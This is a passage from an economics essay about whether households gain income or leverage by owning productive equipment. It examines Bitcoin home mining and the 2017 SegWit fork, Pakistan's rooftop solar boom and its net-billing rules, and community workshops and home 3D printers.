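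The pools are concentrated as well. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, b10c (2025) counted the names that pools leave in their blocks. Foundry had 30% of the computing power, AntPool 19% and ViaBTC 14.5%. Several smaller pools seemed to be relaying AntPool's work under their own names. If those are counted as part of AntPool, six pools mined more than 95% of all blocks. In May 2017, when mining was at its least concentrated since pools took over, the top six mined less than 65%. b10c adds that home mining is still negligible next to industrial mining.

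More recent figures are similar. In mid-2026, D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* listed 23 pools, three of which together had more than half the computing power. Binance later announced that it would close its pool in November. In *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*, Brooks (2026) expected the closure to push miners towards larger operators.

These shares overstate pool operators' power over their members, since a miner can switch pools in minutes. But small miners gain no leverage by shutting down their machines. If a tenth of the world's mining power stopped, blocks would slow down for a couple of weeks, the software would lower the difficulty, and the remaining miners would collect the rewards the others gave up. Something similar happened in the first half of November 2026, when blocks slowed to one every 11 minutes. The difficulty fell by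 9%, computing power returned, and two weeks later the difficulty rose by nearly 8%.

### What a home miner earns now

At the difficulty set on 27 November 2026, the world's miners were making about 1,039 million trillion guesses a second, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). A household running one S21 XP all year would make one in every 3.85 million of those guesses. Miners receive about 164,000 new bitcoins a year, so the household's share, including fees, would be 0.043 bitcoins. That is worth about $1,860 at the price of $43,230 given in EconoTimes' *Bitcoin and Major Crypto Assets Extend Dec. 5 Market Sell-Off* (2026).

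The machine draws 3,645 watts, more than two electric heaters, and uses about 31,900 kilowatt-hours a year. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $4,790 a year.

The bitcoin price had fallen steeply in the preceding weeks. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) reports a drop of almost 14% on 3 December, after American security agencies urged upgrades to encryption. The table therefore repeats the calculation using the price at the end of October.

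| One S21 XP for a year | Revenue | Result at 15 cents per kWh | Result at 5 cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin at $43,230 | $1,860 | −$2,930 | +$260 |
| Bitcoin at $81,287 | $3,490 | −$1,300 | +$1,900 |

(The results leave out the price of the machine, repairs, cooling and pool fees.)

So even at the October price, a household loses money running the same machine that earns an industrial site a profit. At this difficulty, bitcoin would have to reach about $111,000 for the household to cover its electricity costs, and a price that high would draw in more miners and raise the difficulty. Buying an older machine second-hand doesn't help. Belov calculates that the S19K Pro, an earlier model, covers its electricity costs only when power is below about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 5.9 cents for the S21 XP.

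There are exceptions. Mining turns all its electricity into heat, so a household that already warms its rooms with plain electric heaters could mine instead and get back nearly 40% of the cost, though a heat pump would usually save it more. A household with electricity it can't otherwise use might also come out ahead. A few people get lucky. EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) counts the blocks that miners won outside the ordinary pools up to 28 November. Each was worth over $130,000 at the December price, but they made up fewer than one block in a thousand, and not all the winners were mining at home.

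Industrial miners have suffered too, and their mining machines earn little or no rent. But they also own large sites with working power supplies, which are scarce and which households don't have. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) describes large mining companies signing contracts worth billions of dollars to supply AI data centres, including Hut 8, which had $26.6 billion of such contracts. Mining shares rose by 56% in early 2026 while bitcoin fell by 17%, because investors increasingly valued the companies for their energy infrastructure.

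### The 2017 dispute over the rules

Ordinary users did better in arguments over Bitcoin's rules. Besides mining, people can use a home computer to run a node, which keeps a full copy of the ledger and checks every new block. Running a node pays nothing, but the node rejects any block that breaks the rules its owner has chosen, however much computing power went into it.

By 2017 Bitcoin's blocks were running short of room for payments. Companies including Coinbase, BitPay and Bitmain wanted larger blocks. A loose coalition of developers, node operators and ordinary users objected that they would centralize the network, according to *The Blocksize War*, a summary of Jonathan Bier's book of that name. Developers had written an alternative called SegWit, which made room for more payments while keeping the old limit. But it needed the support of 95% of blocks, and miners had withheld it for months.

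In March a developer using the name Shaolin Fry proposed BIP 148, a way around them. From 1 August, nodes running his software would reject every block that did not signal support for SegWit. This was a "user-activated soft fork", in which node owners start enforcing tighter rules on a fixed date, whether or not miners agree.

The threat had force because miners need somebody to accept their coins. They pay their electricity bills in ordinary money, and their chips are useless for anything but mining. If exchanges and buyers rejected a miner's blocks, he would have spent the electricity for nothing, while a node owner would lose much less by refusing his coins. The strength of the threat depended on how much trade the node owners accounted for. In *-bip148 option* (2017), a discussion among Bitcoin's developers, one participant argued that the change would succeed if an "economic majority"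 supported it, because miners end up on whichever chain is most profitable.

Bitcoin Magazine's *Here's Why All Rational Miners Will Activate SegWit Through BIP148* explained before the event that miners who ignored the deadline also risked losing their rewards. If the chain split in two, nodes running the old software would accept the new chain, since its blocks obeyed the old rules too, and would switch to it if it ever became longer. Every reward that miners had earned on the old chain since the split would then vanish. Miners on the new chain did not face this risk, because nodes running the new software would never accept the old chain.

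The split over SegWit did not happen. In May many of the largest companies and miners had agreed among themselves to adopt SegWit and then double the block size. In late July, days before the deadline, miners began enforcing their own rule, BIP 91, under which they rejected blocks without the SegWit signal. SegWit took effect on 24 August. In November prominent supporters of larger blocks, including Bitmain's Jihan Wu, abandoned the agreed plan to double the block size.

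Writers disagree about how much of this the users achieved. Braiins' *Anniversary of the BIP148 UASF* (2020), from a firm that runs a mining pool, credits the threat with putting Bitcoin's future in the hands of users rather than miners. Lopp's *BIP-110 Post Mortem* replies to such accounts that the user fork "never actually triggered", because BIP 91 had defused it. That is true, but the threat could have worked without being carried out. The timing suggests that the deadline hurried the miners. On the other hand, they already had a deal that promised them larger blocks in return, and several of the biggest exchanges had not committed to BIP 148. It's impossible to say whether the miners would have moved without the threat.

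The events of November seem to be better evidence of users' power, because this time the companies and miners wanted a change and could not count on everyone else to accept it. According to the reading notes in What I Just Read's *The Blocksize War by Jonathan Bier* (2023), Bier also dates the end of the conflict to their surrender.

A second attempt in August 2026 shows how little nodes can do by themselves. Supporters of BIP-110, a proposal to limit the pictures and other data that people store in Bitcoin's ledger, set their nodes to reject blocks that didn't signal support. One supporter, replying to Atack's *BIP 110* (2026), put the number of nodes at 18,000. But only 2.53% of blocks had signalled support in the two weeks before the deadline, according to The Block's *Bitcoin's BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026). The chain split, and the supporters'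 branch produced four blocks before its miners gave up. Lopp, who had opposed BIP-110 from the start, blames its lack of "economic weight", meaning that hardly any exchanges, large companies or wealthy holders backed it. BIP-110 also offered miners less income from fees, so it was harder to win their support for it than for SegWit. Still, miners lost nothing by ignoring thousands of nodes whose owners bought few of their coins.

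The victory of 2017 gave node owners a say over the rules of the money they used, which matters to anyone with savings in it, but it brought them no income. Mining rewards kept going to the largest miners, and the pools became more concentrated in the following years. The users' leverage also came more from what they could buy than from the computers they owned. People with no wages or savings could still run a node at home, but miners would have little reason to care which blocks it rejected.

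## Rooftop solar in Pakistan

Home miners lose money mainly because households pay much more for electricity than industrial sites do. The same high price can make it worthwhile for households to generate their own. Pakistani households and firms have bought enough solar panels to disrupt the national grid's finances, and in 2026 they publicly fought the regulator over the price of their spare electricity.

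### How the boom happened

Electricity tariffs in Pakistan rose by nearly 140% between the financial years 2021 and 2025, while the price of imported panels fell by about 60%. *Pakistan’s Solar Boom Reaches 7,000 MW as Govt Moves to Replace* (Bilal, 2026) attributes these figures to a talk by the government's energy adviser, who also named the fall of the rupee as a cause. By August 2024, many households were paying more for electricity than for rent, according to a Bloomberg report cited by CASS (2025), a think tank in Islamabad. The supply was also unreliable, so panels offered protection from both power cuts and high bills.

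Solar panels are now cheap. REN21, an international network on renewable energy policy, puts the import price at 11.6 US cents per watt, including a 10% sales tax that the government had recently added. At that price, the panels for a five-kilowatt system cost $580, though the buyer also has to pay for an inverter, a frame and installation.

Nobody knows exactly how many solar panels Pakistan has. pv magazine's *Geopolitical shield* (2026) puts 2024 imports from China at roughly 16 gigawatts (GW), and Arab News' *Pakistan overhauls rooftop solar policy, cuts rates for excess power* (2026) puts total imports that year at 22 GW. In February 2026 the power minister, Awais Leghari, told parliament that homes and firms had 20 to 22 GW of solar capacity. Dawn's *Net metering billing* cites a research institute's estimate of over 33 GW. The official count is reliable only for systems with a meter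 that records what they send to the grid. Their capacity grew from 190 megawatts (MW) in the financial year 2020 to 6,978 MW in 2026, so on either estimate of total capacity, most of the country's panels are outside the metering scheme.

The grid has lost a lot of daytime sales. In Pakistan's sunshine, a kilowatt of panels yields around 1,400 kilowatt-hours a year, so 20 GW yields about 28 billion kilowatt-hours. Not all of that replaced grid power, since some panels took over from diesel generators or let people run pumps and air conditioners they couldn't afford to run before. But Arab News reports that solar's share of the country's energy mix rose from 4% in 2021 to between 14% and 25% in 2024–25, and attributes a significant fall in daytime grid demand to the new panels.

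### Why a roof can beat a cheaper solar farm

Solar electricity costs more from a household roof than from a large solar farm. In 2024 the investment bank Lazard estimated that unsubsidized solar electricity in the United States cost 2.9 to 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour from a large farm and 12.2 to 28.4 cents from a household system. A farm's builders can install thousands of identical panels in rows, point them in the best direction and do the paperwork once, while each roof needs its own design, site visit and sales work. Part of this gap reflects American wages and permits, so it is probably narrower in Pakistan, but it won't have disappeared.

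Most households would do badly if they had to sell their power in competition with solar farms, but they avoid paying the retail price for any power they produce and use themselves. That price covers generation, the wires, electricity that leaks or is stolen on the way, and the upkeep of power stations that may not be running. Dawn's *A net-metering nightmare* (2026) puts the retail price of grid power for solar owners at 37 to 55 rupees per unit before taxes and surcharges, and the average price of energy from the country's power stations at around 10 or 11 rupees. Rooftop power is worth having if it costs less than the retail price, even if it costs more than energy from the power stations. But much of the retail price covers costs that remain after a customer stops buying from the grid.

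### The bill for idle power stations

Pakistan persuaded investors to build power stations by promising capacity payments, which are fixed sums for keeping a plant available whether or not anyone needs its electricity. Many of the contracts run for decades, and many of the payments rise when the rupee falls. The distribution companies, which sell power to the public, recover most of this fixed cost by adding to the price of each unit of electricity.

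Suppose ten households each buy 200 units a month. Fuel costs 10 rupees per unit, and capacity payments total 40,000 rupees a month. Spread over 2,000 units, those payments add 20 rupees per unit, so the price is 30 rupees per unit and each household pays 6,000 rupees a month.

Two of the households install panels and batteries and stop buying grid power. The same 40,000 rupees must then be spread over 1,600 units, so the price rises to 35 rupees a unit and each remaining household's bill to 7,000. The two that left avoid 12,000 rupees of bills, but the country saves only 4,000 rupees of fuel. The eight that stayed pay the other 8,000. Panels also save more money at 35 rupees than at 30, so others may follow. If two more leave, the price rises above 43 rupees.

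The owners of the power stations lose nothing in this example, but in practice the distribution companies don't always collect enough to pay them. The shortfall builds up as what Pakistanis call circular debt. *Pakistan's Solar Surge* (Bazilian and Chattopadhyay, 2026) counts this debt among the causes of the solar boom. Much of what the owners do receive comes from customers. In August 2026 the power companies asked to recover another 34 billion rupees from customers, a large part of it for idle plants, according to *Power firms seek to recover Rs34b from consumers* (Bhutta, 2026).

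Solar owners did not sign the contracts for those plants. According to Dawn, the Sustainable Development Policy Institute, a Pakistani think tank, argues that net metering exposed problems the system already had. That seems right about where the costs came from, but families without panels still pay higher bills when their neighbours buy them.

### Net metering and net billing

Solar panels produce more power than most households need at noon and none after dark, so households without a battery export power by day and import it at night. Under net metering, which Pakistan adopted in 2015, each exported unit cancelled one imported unit. Owners in effect received the retail price for these exports and used the grid as a free battery. The utility paid about 26 rupees per unit for any surplus left over.

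Under net billing, a household pays the full tariff for all the electricity it imports and gets a lower price for all it exports. The *National Electric Power Regulatory Authority (Prosumer) Regulations, 2026* (2026), which the electricity regulator, NEPRA, issued on 9 February, set that lower price at the national average cost of energy. (A "prosumer" both produces and consumes electricity.) NEPRA also moved existing owners to net billing, but gave them the old, higher export price of 26 rupees until their agreements ran out.

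A hypothetical household uses 900 units of electricity a month, and its panels produce the same amount. The household uses 600 of the units its panels produce directly, exports the other 300 by day and imports 300 at night. Grid electricity costs 40 rupees a unit.

| Rules | Charge for imports (rupees) | Credit for exports (rupees) | Monthly bill (rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No panels | 36,000 | – | 36,000 |
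| Net metering | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0 |
| February 2026 rules, existing owner | 12,000 | 7,800 | 4,200 |
| February 2026 rules, new owner | 12,000 | 3,300 | 8,700 |

Each exported unit now earns a new owner 73% less than it used to. The panels still save 27,300 rupees a month out of 36,000 because the household uses most of its solar power itself, and the regulator cannot control the value of that power.

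Exporting a third of the output seems typical. Manzoor (2026), in *Net billing may cut solar-related revenue exposure, but not DISCO stress*, reports that metered systems exported just under 2 billion units in the financial year 2024–25. CASS puts their capacity halfway through that year at 4,124 MW, which should have produced about 5.8 billion units. The example also fits Leghari's claim that the new rules would reduce owners' annual returns from 50% to 37%, a fall of about a quarter, much like the household's. Both of his figures may be too high, but the ratio between them is believable.

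### Who owns the panels and who pays

About 466,000 customers had net metering in February 2026, compared with some 38 million who bought from the grid, according to Profit's *Power Division files review petition with NEPRA on Prosumer Regulations 2026* (2026). That is little more than one in a hundred. Their systems are also large. Leghari attributes about 2,200 MW to industry and 4,800 MW to shops, offices and homes. Dividing the 4,800 MW among the net-metering customers gives more than 10 kW each, twice the size of a modest household system.

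The rules help explain this. Only customers with a three-phase connection, the kind that large houses and businesses have, may apply. Applicants also need a roof and savings. Utilities must reject new systems once those already connected reach 80% of the local transformer's capacity, so early buyers on a crowded street can shut out later applicants.

Owners outside the scheme are probably a more mixed group, because they can buy a panel or two without anyone's approval. A researcher quoted by Dawn objects to calling solar owners a privileged class, and points out that many were responding to high tariffs and poor supply. But people who rent a room or cannot raise the money for panels are still left out.

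How much other customers pay for net metering depends on what is counted. Manzoor, drawing on a study by the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics (PIDE), puts the retail value of a year's exports at 52.93 billion rupees. The utilities received that electricity, which was worth 21.97 billion at the price in the new rules. If the 37.6 million customers who rely entirely on the grid covered the difference of about 31 billion, they would each pay around 70 rupees a month. The government's adviser gave a much larger figure of 101 billion rupees for the effect on revenue in 2024, which presumably also includes electricity that solar owners generated for themselves instead of buying.

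Most panels never export power, but they still reduce the grid's income because their owners buy less from it. This shifts more costs onto other customers than payments for exports do. PIDE's *From Net Metering to Net Billing* explains that most of the system's costs are fixed, while customers pay by the unit. Cutting the export price doesn't fix this, and it gives owners a reason to buy even less from the grid.

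### The fight over the new rules

NEPRA published draft rules and held a hearing, then issued the rules a couple of days later without changing a clause. Dawn cites reports that NEPRA stopped dozens of customers, researchers and business representatives from proposing alternatives at the hearing. The rules cut the export price, shortened new agreements from seven years to five, and let the regulator revise the price during an agreement.

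Arab News and Zamir's *Why did Pakistan overhaul its rooftop solar rules?* both reported that existing owners would stay on their contracts until expiry. Their agreements did survive, but the text of the rules replaced the one-for-one exchange from the next billing cycle. In the example above, that would have raised an existing owner's monthly bill from zero to 4,200 rupees.

The change caused an immediate outcry. Sharmila Faruqui, a politician from the Pakistan Peoples Party, called it "broad daylight robbery" and said the government was punishing people for following its own clean-energy policy. Leghari defended the change in parliament. *No immediate changes in net metering policy for existing consumers, clarifies minister*, in The News, reports his recollection that his wife complained he had increased her bill.

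Within days Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif told the Power Division, Leghari's ministry, to challenge the regulator's decision and protect existing contracts. He did not ask it to save net metering for everybody. His office also wanted to keep the burden off the 37.6 million customers who used only grid electricity, according to Aaj News' *NEPRA’s solar regulations*. NEPRA then drafted an amendment and issued the final version at the start of April. Under the text printed in Business Recorder's *Pre-Feb 9, 2026 solar agreements* (2026), anyone with an agreement from before 9 February keeps the old price and billing method until it expires, but loses both if they change the system's maximum output.

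Small owners won another concession. Before February, systems of up to 25 kilowatts could go through the local utility without a fee. The February rules required even household systems to get approval from the regulator, NEPRA, and pay it a fee. In late April the Power Division asked NEPRA to reverse this (Press Information Department, 2026), and The Standard (2026) reports that NEPRA agreed amid public anger. By August utilities could approve these systems themselves.

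People who had not yet signed agreements did worse. Business Recorder's *Prosumers seek reasonable transition period for net-metering regime* describes a petition asking NEPRA to phase out net metering slowly, perhaps by mid-2030, on behalf of middle-class families who had saved for panels but not applied in time. Pakistan Tribune's *Net Billing vs Net Metering in Pakistan* (2026) reports that, as of 2 December 2026, new owners were on net billing and existing agreements were protected until they expired. In August, NEPRA had told utilities to finish connecting customers who had paid and completed the required steps before the February deadline.

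A protected agreement from January 2026 should last until about 2033 if the utility honours it. In June, Daily Pakistan's *LESCO under fire for seeking records after Billing Solar Consumers against Agreements* (2026) reported that Lahore's utility was billing some owners contrary to their agreements. On 5 December, the same utility was also reported to be moving solar users to net billing. When the old agreements end, any renewal will be at the lower price.

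### What gave the owners leverage

The owners did not win by withholding electricity. Pakistan has power stations standing idle, and a utility that lost the midday exports could replace them for about 10 or 11 rupees a unit. An owner without a battery has no other use for her surplus. She cannot sell it to a neighbour over the utility's lines either, because the rules forbid it. (Customers can avoid depending on an outside utility if they jointly own the lines, as members of rural electric cooperatives do.)

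Under the bargaining rule, she would get a low price if she negotiated alone. A surplus unit is worth nothing to her and 11 rupees to the utility, so an equal split would give her 5.5 rupees. The regulated price of 11 rupees is twice that, and the old retail credit was several times more. Policy gave her these better terms, although her exports should earn somewhat more than power from a distant plant, because a neighbour uses them and less power is lost in transmission.

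Owners did have a signed agreement and the attention of politicians. It is hard to say how much each contributed, but the agreement seems to have mattered a lot, because the government rescued those who had one and left would-be buyers to the new rules, even though both groups were angry. Owners' small numbers may also have helped. Keeping their terms cost each of the other customers very little, while losing them would have cost an owner thousands of rupees a month. Political scientists often find that small groups with a lot at stake beat large groups whose members each have little at stake. If that was true here, the same tactic would work less well once half the country had panels, because far fewer customers would be left to cover the cost.

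Owners can also buy less from the grid, which costs the utilities money. Under net billing, a household earns 11 rupees for each unit it exports but saves at least 37 for each unit it stores for the evening. A battery is therefore worthwhile if storing a unit costs less than 26 rupees, ignoring the small loss of energy. Suppose a battery costs $150 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 4,000 cycles. At 283 rupees to the dollar, storage then costs about 11 rupees per unit before interest. Dialogue Earth's *Pakistan’s solar journey is feeling the heat from cost shifting* predicts that Pakistanis will buy fewer panels without batteries and more with them.

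The authorities clearly worry about this. Dawn lists keeping customers on the grid among the aims of the February rules, but critics replied that the rules would drive them off it. Pakistan Today's *Industrial Grid Use Under Threat as DISCOs Raise Fees* (2026) describes two possible responses. Officials are under pressure to cut tariffs, which would reward customers for staying. But distribution companies have proposed raising the fixed charges that industrial customers pay regardless of how much electricity they use, which would reduce their savings from solar power. A firm can escape such a charge only by disconnecting completely, which requires enough panels and batteries to get through several dark winter days in a row.

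So the panels protect their owners fairly well as buyers of power, but much less as sellers. Only a tax on the panels could take away what a household saves by using its own power. Its export income depends on a price that the regulator can change, and it has no other buyer. The government may yet extend ownership to households without panels. In The Express Tribune's *Pakistan seeks financing for household solar revolution* (2026), a minister credits households with building a decentralized electricity system. The Sustainable Development Policy Institute suggests giving poorer customers solar equipment in place of their monthly bill subsidies. That would spread the savings, but it would also leave fewer paying customers to cover the capacity payments.

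### California's harsher terms

California had well over a million solar roofs when its regulator made a similar change. The first proposal, in December 2021, included a monthly charge of about $8 per kilowatt of panels. Owners and installers protested, the governor said the plan needed more work, and the regulator eventually dropped the charge. But it still cut the credit for exported power for anyone who applied after mid-April 2023. The average credit fell by about 75%, from roughly the retail price to what the power was worth to the utilities. Existing owners kept their old terms for 20 years from the date they connected.

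California's new buyers lost more than Pakistan's did, because their returns left them less margin. California's regulator designed its rates so that a system would pay for itself in about nine years. At a return of 37%, the figure Leghari gave, it would take under three. Californians rushed to apply before the deadline, and then demand fell sharply. The US solar industry's trade association reported that the state added over 40% less household capacity in 2024 than in 2023. That comparison makes the fall look steeper, because installers spent part of 2023 working through the rush of applications.

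Most people who still bought panels also bought batteries. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the share of new household systems with a battery rose from about 10% to about 60% within a year. These owners export less power and buy less in the evening, so the export price matters less to them. But a battery adds thousands of dollars to the cost, and many households that could have afforded panels under the old rules cannot afford both.

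## Community workshops and home 3D printers

Rooftop solar pays mainly because it saves households the retail price of electricity. Making goods at home might offer a similar saving. A plastic hook costs a factory a few cents to make, and most of its shop price goes on packaging, transport and retailing. People who could make their own hooks and hinges would avoid those costs. An earlier generation hoped that the electric motor would keep production in small shops. Newer tools such as 3D printers follow digital designs, so their owners can download a good design instead of learning a craft.

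### Fab labs, RepRap and Fab City

A fab lab is a shared workshop whose laser cutters, milling machines and 3D printers work from computer files. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started the first in 2001. Because the labs have similar equipment, people in one can make what people in another have designed. MIT News' *How MIT's fab labs scaled around the world* describes how the idea spread by request to Ghana, South Africa, Norway and India. Gershenfeld later noticed that the number of labs was doubling about every two years.

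The engineer Adrian Bowyer, at the University of Bath, wanted people to own the machines themselves. His RepRap is a 3D printer, which melts a plastic thread called filament and lays it down in thin layers to form a solid object. It can also print many of its own parts, so an owner can make a set for a friend. In *RepRap*, Jones, Haufe and colleagues compare the arrangement to clover and bees, because people help the printer reproduce by assembling the copies and get useful goods in return.

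The first copy of the printer started working in May 2008. By late 2009, the materials for a newer model cost about €350, while the cheapest comparable commercial machine sold for around €12,000. Printing the plastic parts for one copy took about 58 hours at normal speed. Jones and colleagues estimate that the number of machines based on the design grew from four to about 2,500 in less than two years.

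RepRap owners got their printers cheaply because Bowyer's team gave the designs away and let anyone copy them royalty-free. Free designs are a good way to spread ownership, but a RepRap earns its owner no rent, since the neighbours can print their own.

Barcelona's plan was more ambitious. In 2014 its mayor challenged cities to produce everything they consume by 2054. Fab City, the resulting network, uses the phrase "(almost) everything" in its handbook. Cities now import products and export rubbish. Under the plan, they would mostly exchange designs, and make goods themselves from local or recycled materials.

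### What the workshops have achieved

There were over 1,300 fab labs in 2018, according to Trellis' *Fab City, the global circular economy movement centered around local makers*. If the number had kept doubling every two years, there would now be more than 20,000. The Fab Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the network, counted more than 2,700 in *Celebrating 15 Years of Innovation* (2024). Its website has since given both 2,300 and 2,500. These counts are rough, but growth seems to have slowed a great deal or stopped.

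Fab City's 56 members have made its pledge, but that count doesn't measure how much they produce. Its targets also vary. urbanNext's *The Biggest Fab City Prototype to Date* describes Poblenou, a Barcelona district that served as a test site, as aiming to make at least half of what it consumes by 2054. Even half would be very hard, because much of what a city consumes is food, energy and building materials, which a laser cutter does little to supply.

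Few workshops seem to support themselves by selling what they make. Many teach, and let members build prototypes and small batches. Cavalcanti, Cocciole and colleagues (2021), in *Design*, write that most American workshops without a parent institution are close to insolvency, although their report comes from two organisations that support such workshops and want governments to fund them. Membership fees have not always been enough either. TechShop, an American workshop chain that relied largely on them, ran out of money and closed in 2017.

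### When printing beats a factory

Factories make most small plastic parts by injection moulding, forcing molten plastic into a metal mould. The mould is expensive, but each part takes seconds to make. A 3D printer needs no mould but may take hours per part. *Fast Mass-Production of Medical Safety Shields under COVID-19 Quarantine*, a paper on university workshops' production of face shields, uses a formula that divides the cost of a part into material, tooling, and machine time with overheads. Of these, only the tooling cost per part falls steeply as more parts are made.

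Suppose a mould costs $10,000 and each moulded part then costs $0.20, while a printed part costs $3. Moulding saves $2.80 a part, so it recovers the price of the mould after about 3,600 parts (10,000 ÷ 2.80).

| Number of identical parts | Cost of each if moulded | Cost of each if printed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100.20 | $3.00 |
| 1,000 | $10.20 | $3.00 |
| 3,600 | $2.98 | $3.00 |
| 10,000 | $1.20 | $3.00 |
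| 100,000 | $0.30 | $3.00 |

Serving a small town doesn't protect a workshop from factory competition. A factory can sell the same part everywhere, so whether it makes the part depends on how many people in the world want it. If 50 people in each of 1,000 towns want the same hook, a factory will make all 50,000.

A community workshop can compete with factories mainly on things that few people want in exactly the same form, such as a knob for a discontinued cooker, a bracket that fits one awkward wall, or a prototype that its designer will change next week. Printing also has an advantage when a buyer needs something before a factory can make a mould. A designer or repairer can earn a living from such jobs, but customers are paying largely for her skill.

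### What a household can save

A household that prints items for its own use only needs to make them for less than they cost in a shop. Joshua Pearce, an engineer who promotes open-source hardware, led the best-known studies of these savings. In 2013 his group priced 20 household items that people could print from free designs. It estimated that a family printing them would save between $300 and $2,000 a year, enough to pay for the printer in four months to two years.

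The estimate assumes that the family would otherwise have bought all 20 items that year. It implies an average saving of $15 to $100 per item, which is a lot for small plastic goods. At that rate, a family that replaced only three purchases would save $45 to $300. A family would save nothing by printing ornaments it would never have bought.

In 2017 Pearce and a colleague had a relative novice print 26 items. Over five years, the printer would return a little over 100% on its price if the items replaced cheap shop-bought equivalents, and 986% if they replaced expensive ones. The return therefore depends mostly on what the household would have bought instead. Printers have become cheaper since then, which improves the return, but even on the optimistic figures a printer is a useful household appliance rather than a source of income.

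### Protective equipment in 2020

Small-scale fabrication had its greatest success early in the Covid pandemic, when hospitals ran short of masks, gowns and face shields as Chinese factories closed and demand soared. Cavalcanti and colleagues collected reports from 1,878 individuals and groups in 86 countries, who made at least 48.3 million items between March and November 2020, just over half of them face shields. These figures are self-reported, but the researchers checked the larger claims and believe their count missed a great deal of production.

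Small producers responded very quickly. An emergency doctor in Philadelphia asked engineers at Drexel University for help on 24 March. *A Cross University-Led COVID-19 Rapid-Response Effort* (Throckmorton, Bass and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team delivered 90 shields on 3 April, using the home printers of a recent graduate and two other hobbyists.

In *A quantitative analysis of 3D printed face shields and masks during COVID-19*, Novak, Loy and colleagues (2020) ran 37 face-shield designs through the software that prepares files for printing, and estimated that the filament for each shield cost only $0.33 to $1.95. This excludes the clear plastic sheet, the assembly and the labour, and Cavalcanti and colleagues found that 94% of the people involved were unpaid.

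Printing was also slow, at a median of 2 hours 15 minutes per shield. Drexel's team produced about 34,000 shields. At the median speed, 100 printers running day and night would have taken a month to print that many headbands. The team instead got thousands of its headbands from local companies with injection-moulding machines.

A good part of this "maker" success came from ordinary small factories. In the survey data, small manufacturers that had switched to medical supplies made 42.5% of all the items, while workshops and fab labs made 32.5%. At Open Works, a nonprofit workshop in Baltimore, 388 volunteers with printers helped to make 28,270 shields in four months, about 73 per volunteer. A software company in South Carolina shared a design among 20 injection-moulding firms, which made over 4.6 million shields in three months, about 230,000 per firm.

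Quality was a problem too. Drexel's early shields came loose when someone bumped them, and another design fogged up and gave people headaches. Volunteers in Ontario made 25,000 shields, but the frames warped and stuck together when sterilized in an autoclave at 121°C, so the group switched to soaking them in alcohol (Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020, *Optimization of community-led 3D printing for the production of protective face shields*). The volunteers also skipped the usual medical licence to save time, and had recipients sign a liability waiver.

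Respirators, which must seal tightly against the face, were much harder to print. *A systematic review of passing fit testing of the masks and respirators* describes one study in which three printed prototypes failed to fit the people who tried them. Another research group judged its printed masks too leaky for clinical use.

For a few weeks, makers had something that hospitals urgently needed and could not get elsewhere. Most chose to give it away. Open Works sold its shields at cost, which according to BmoreArt's *Amid a Pandemic, Open Works Makes a Case for the Makers* (2020) still brought in enough to rehire staff it had sent home. Grants provided about half the project's funding, according to Mission Investors Exchange's *Makers Unite!*

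Makers might have been able to hold out for a high price, but only briefly. Will Holman, the director of Open Works, told Technical.ly at the time that larger companies were only a week or two from producing shields by injection moulding, and he called his own project a "stopgap". American regulators had also relaxed their requirements for some equipment during the emergency, and makers who couldn't meet the normal requirements would have to stop when the exemption ended.

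Demand fell once larger American manufacturers took over and Chinese exports returned. By December 2020, 58% of the American groups surveyed were still active, and 60% of those had slowed down because local customers wanted less. Nursing homes and shelters still couldn't get supplies, partly because big suppliers required large minimum orders. Over 92% of the American groups accepted orders of under 150 items, which suited these buyers, but many of the buyers didn't know the groups existed. Of the groups that had stopped, 91% said they could start again, mostly if somebody paid for it. That makes them valuable as an emergency reserve, and a government could reasonably pay to keep them ready.

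### From open designs to Bambu Lab

RepRap's licence obliged anyone who improved the printer to publish the improvement. Two companies, Bits from Bytes in Britain and MakerBot in New York, were soon selling machines based on RepRap and publishing their designs. The Czech company Prusa also based its popular i3 printer on RepRap, as HackSpace magazine's *The future of 3D printing with Dr Adrian Bowyer* notes.

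In 2012 MakerBot broke with its earlier practice and kept the design of its new Replicator 2 secret. Many of the hobbyists who had helped to improve its earlier machines felt betrayed. The next year Stratasys, a large maker of industrial 3D printers, bought the company for about $400 million in shares. The hobbyists had no claim on that money, because they had given their work away.

Bambu Lab, a Chinese company founded in 2020, then won over many buyers with closed designs that worked well straight out of the box. Few people who want a printer also want to spend a weekend building one. Bambu's machines were fast, and some cost only a few hundred dollars. These closed machines probably did more than RepRap to put printers into ordinary homes.

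In January 2025, Bambu's customers learned that the company could limit how they used printers they already owned. Bambu announced new firmware, the software built into a machine, for its X1 printers. Other companies' programs would no longer be able to start a print or control the printer directly over a network, and would have to send the job to a Bambu program instead. The company said it wanted to protect printers from hackers, which is a real concern for a device with a heater and an internet connection. Owners feared that it would later restrict what they could print or which filament they could use.

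After a public outcry, Bambu offered a "developer mode" that let owners keep direct control of their printers if they gave up its online services and accepted the security risk. Owners won this partial concession while continuing to use their printers. They could complain publicly, which matters to a company that needs enthusiasts' recommendations, and they could buy their next printer from somebody else. But Bambu could change the terms on machines it had already sold, and that power matters more to people who earn their living with a locked machine.

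### What a workshop must still buy

RepRap printed 48% of its own parts by number, or 13% counting nuts, bolts and washers. *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* (2009), a thesis from the project, lists motors, cable, heating elements and some electronics among the parts that the printer was unlikely to make until the far future. RepRap's website proposes that later versions print their own circuits, but not the chips. A chip factory costs billions of dollars, so chips have larger economies of scale than any other part of the machine.

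Materials are a more frequent expense. Jones and colleagues hoped that people would make their own filament from a small crop of starchy plants, but nearly everyone buys it. In 2020, hobbyists in Philadelphia quickly ran out and couldn't print until a Californian supplier helped. Clear plastic, elastic and filter material for masks also ran short, and some suppliers reported that their raw materials cost six times as much as before. In a shortage, printer owners may have less bargaining power than whoever has the materials.

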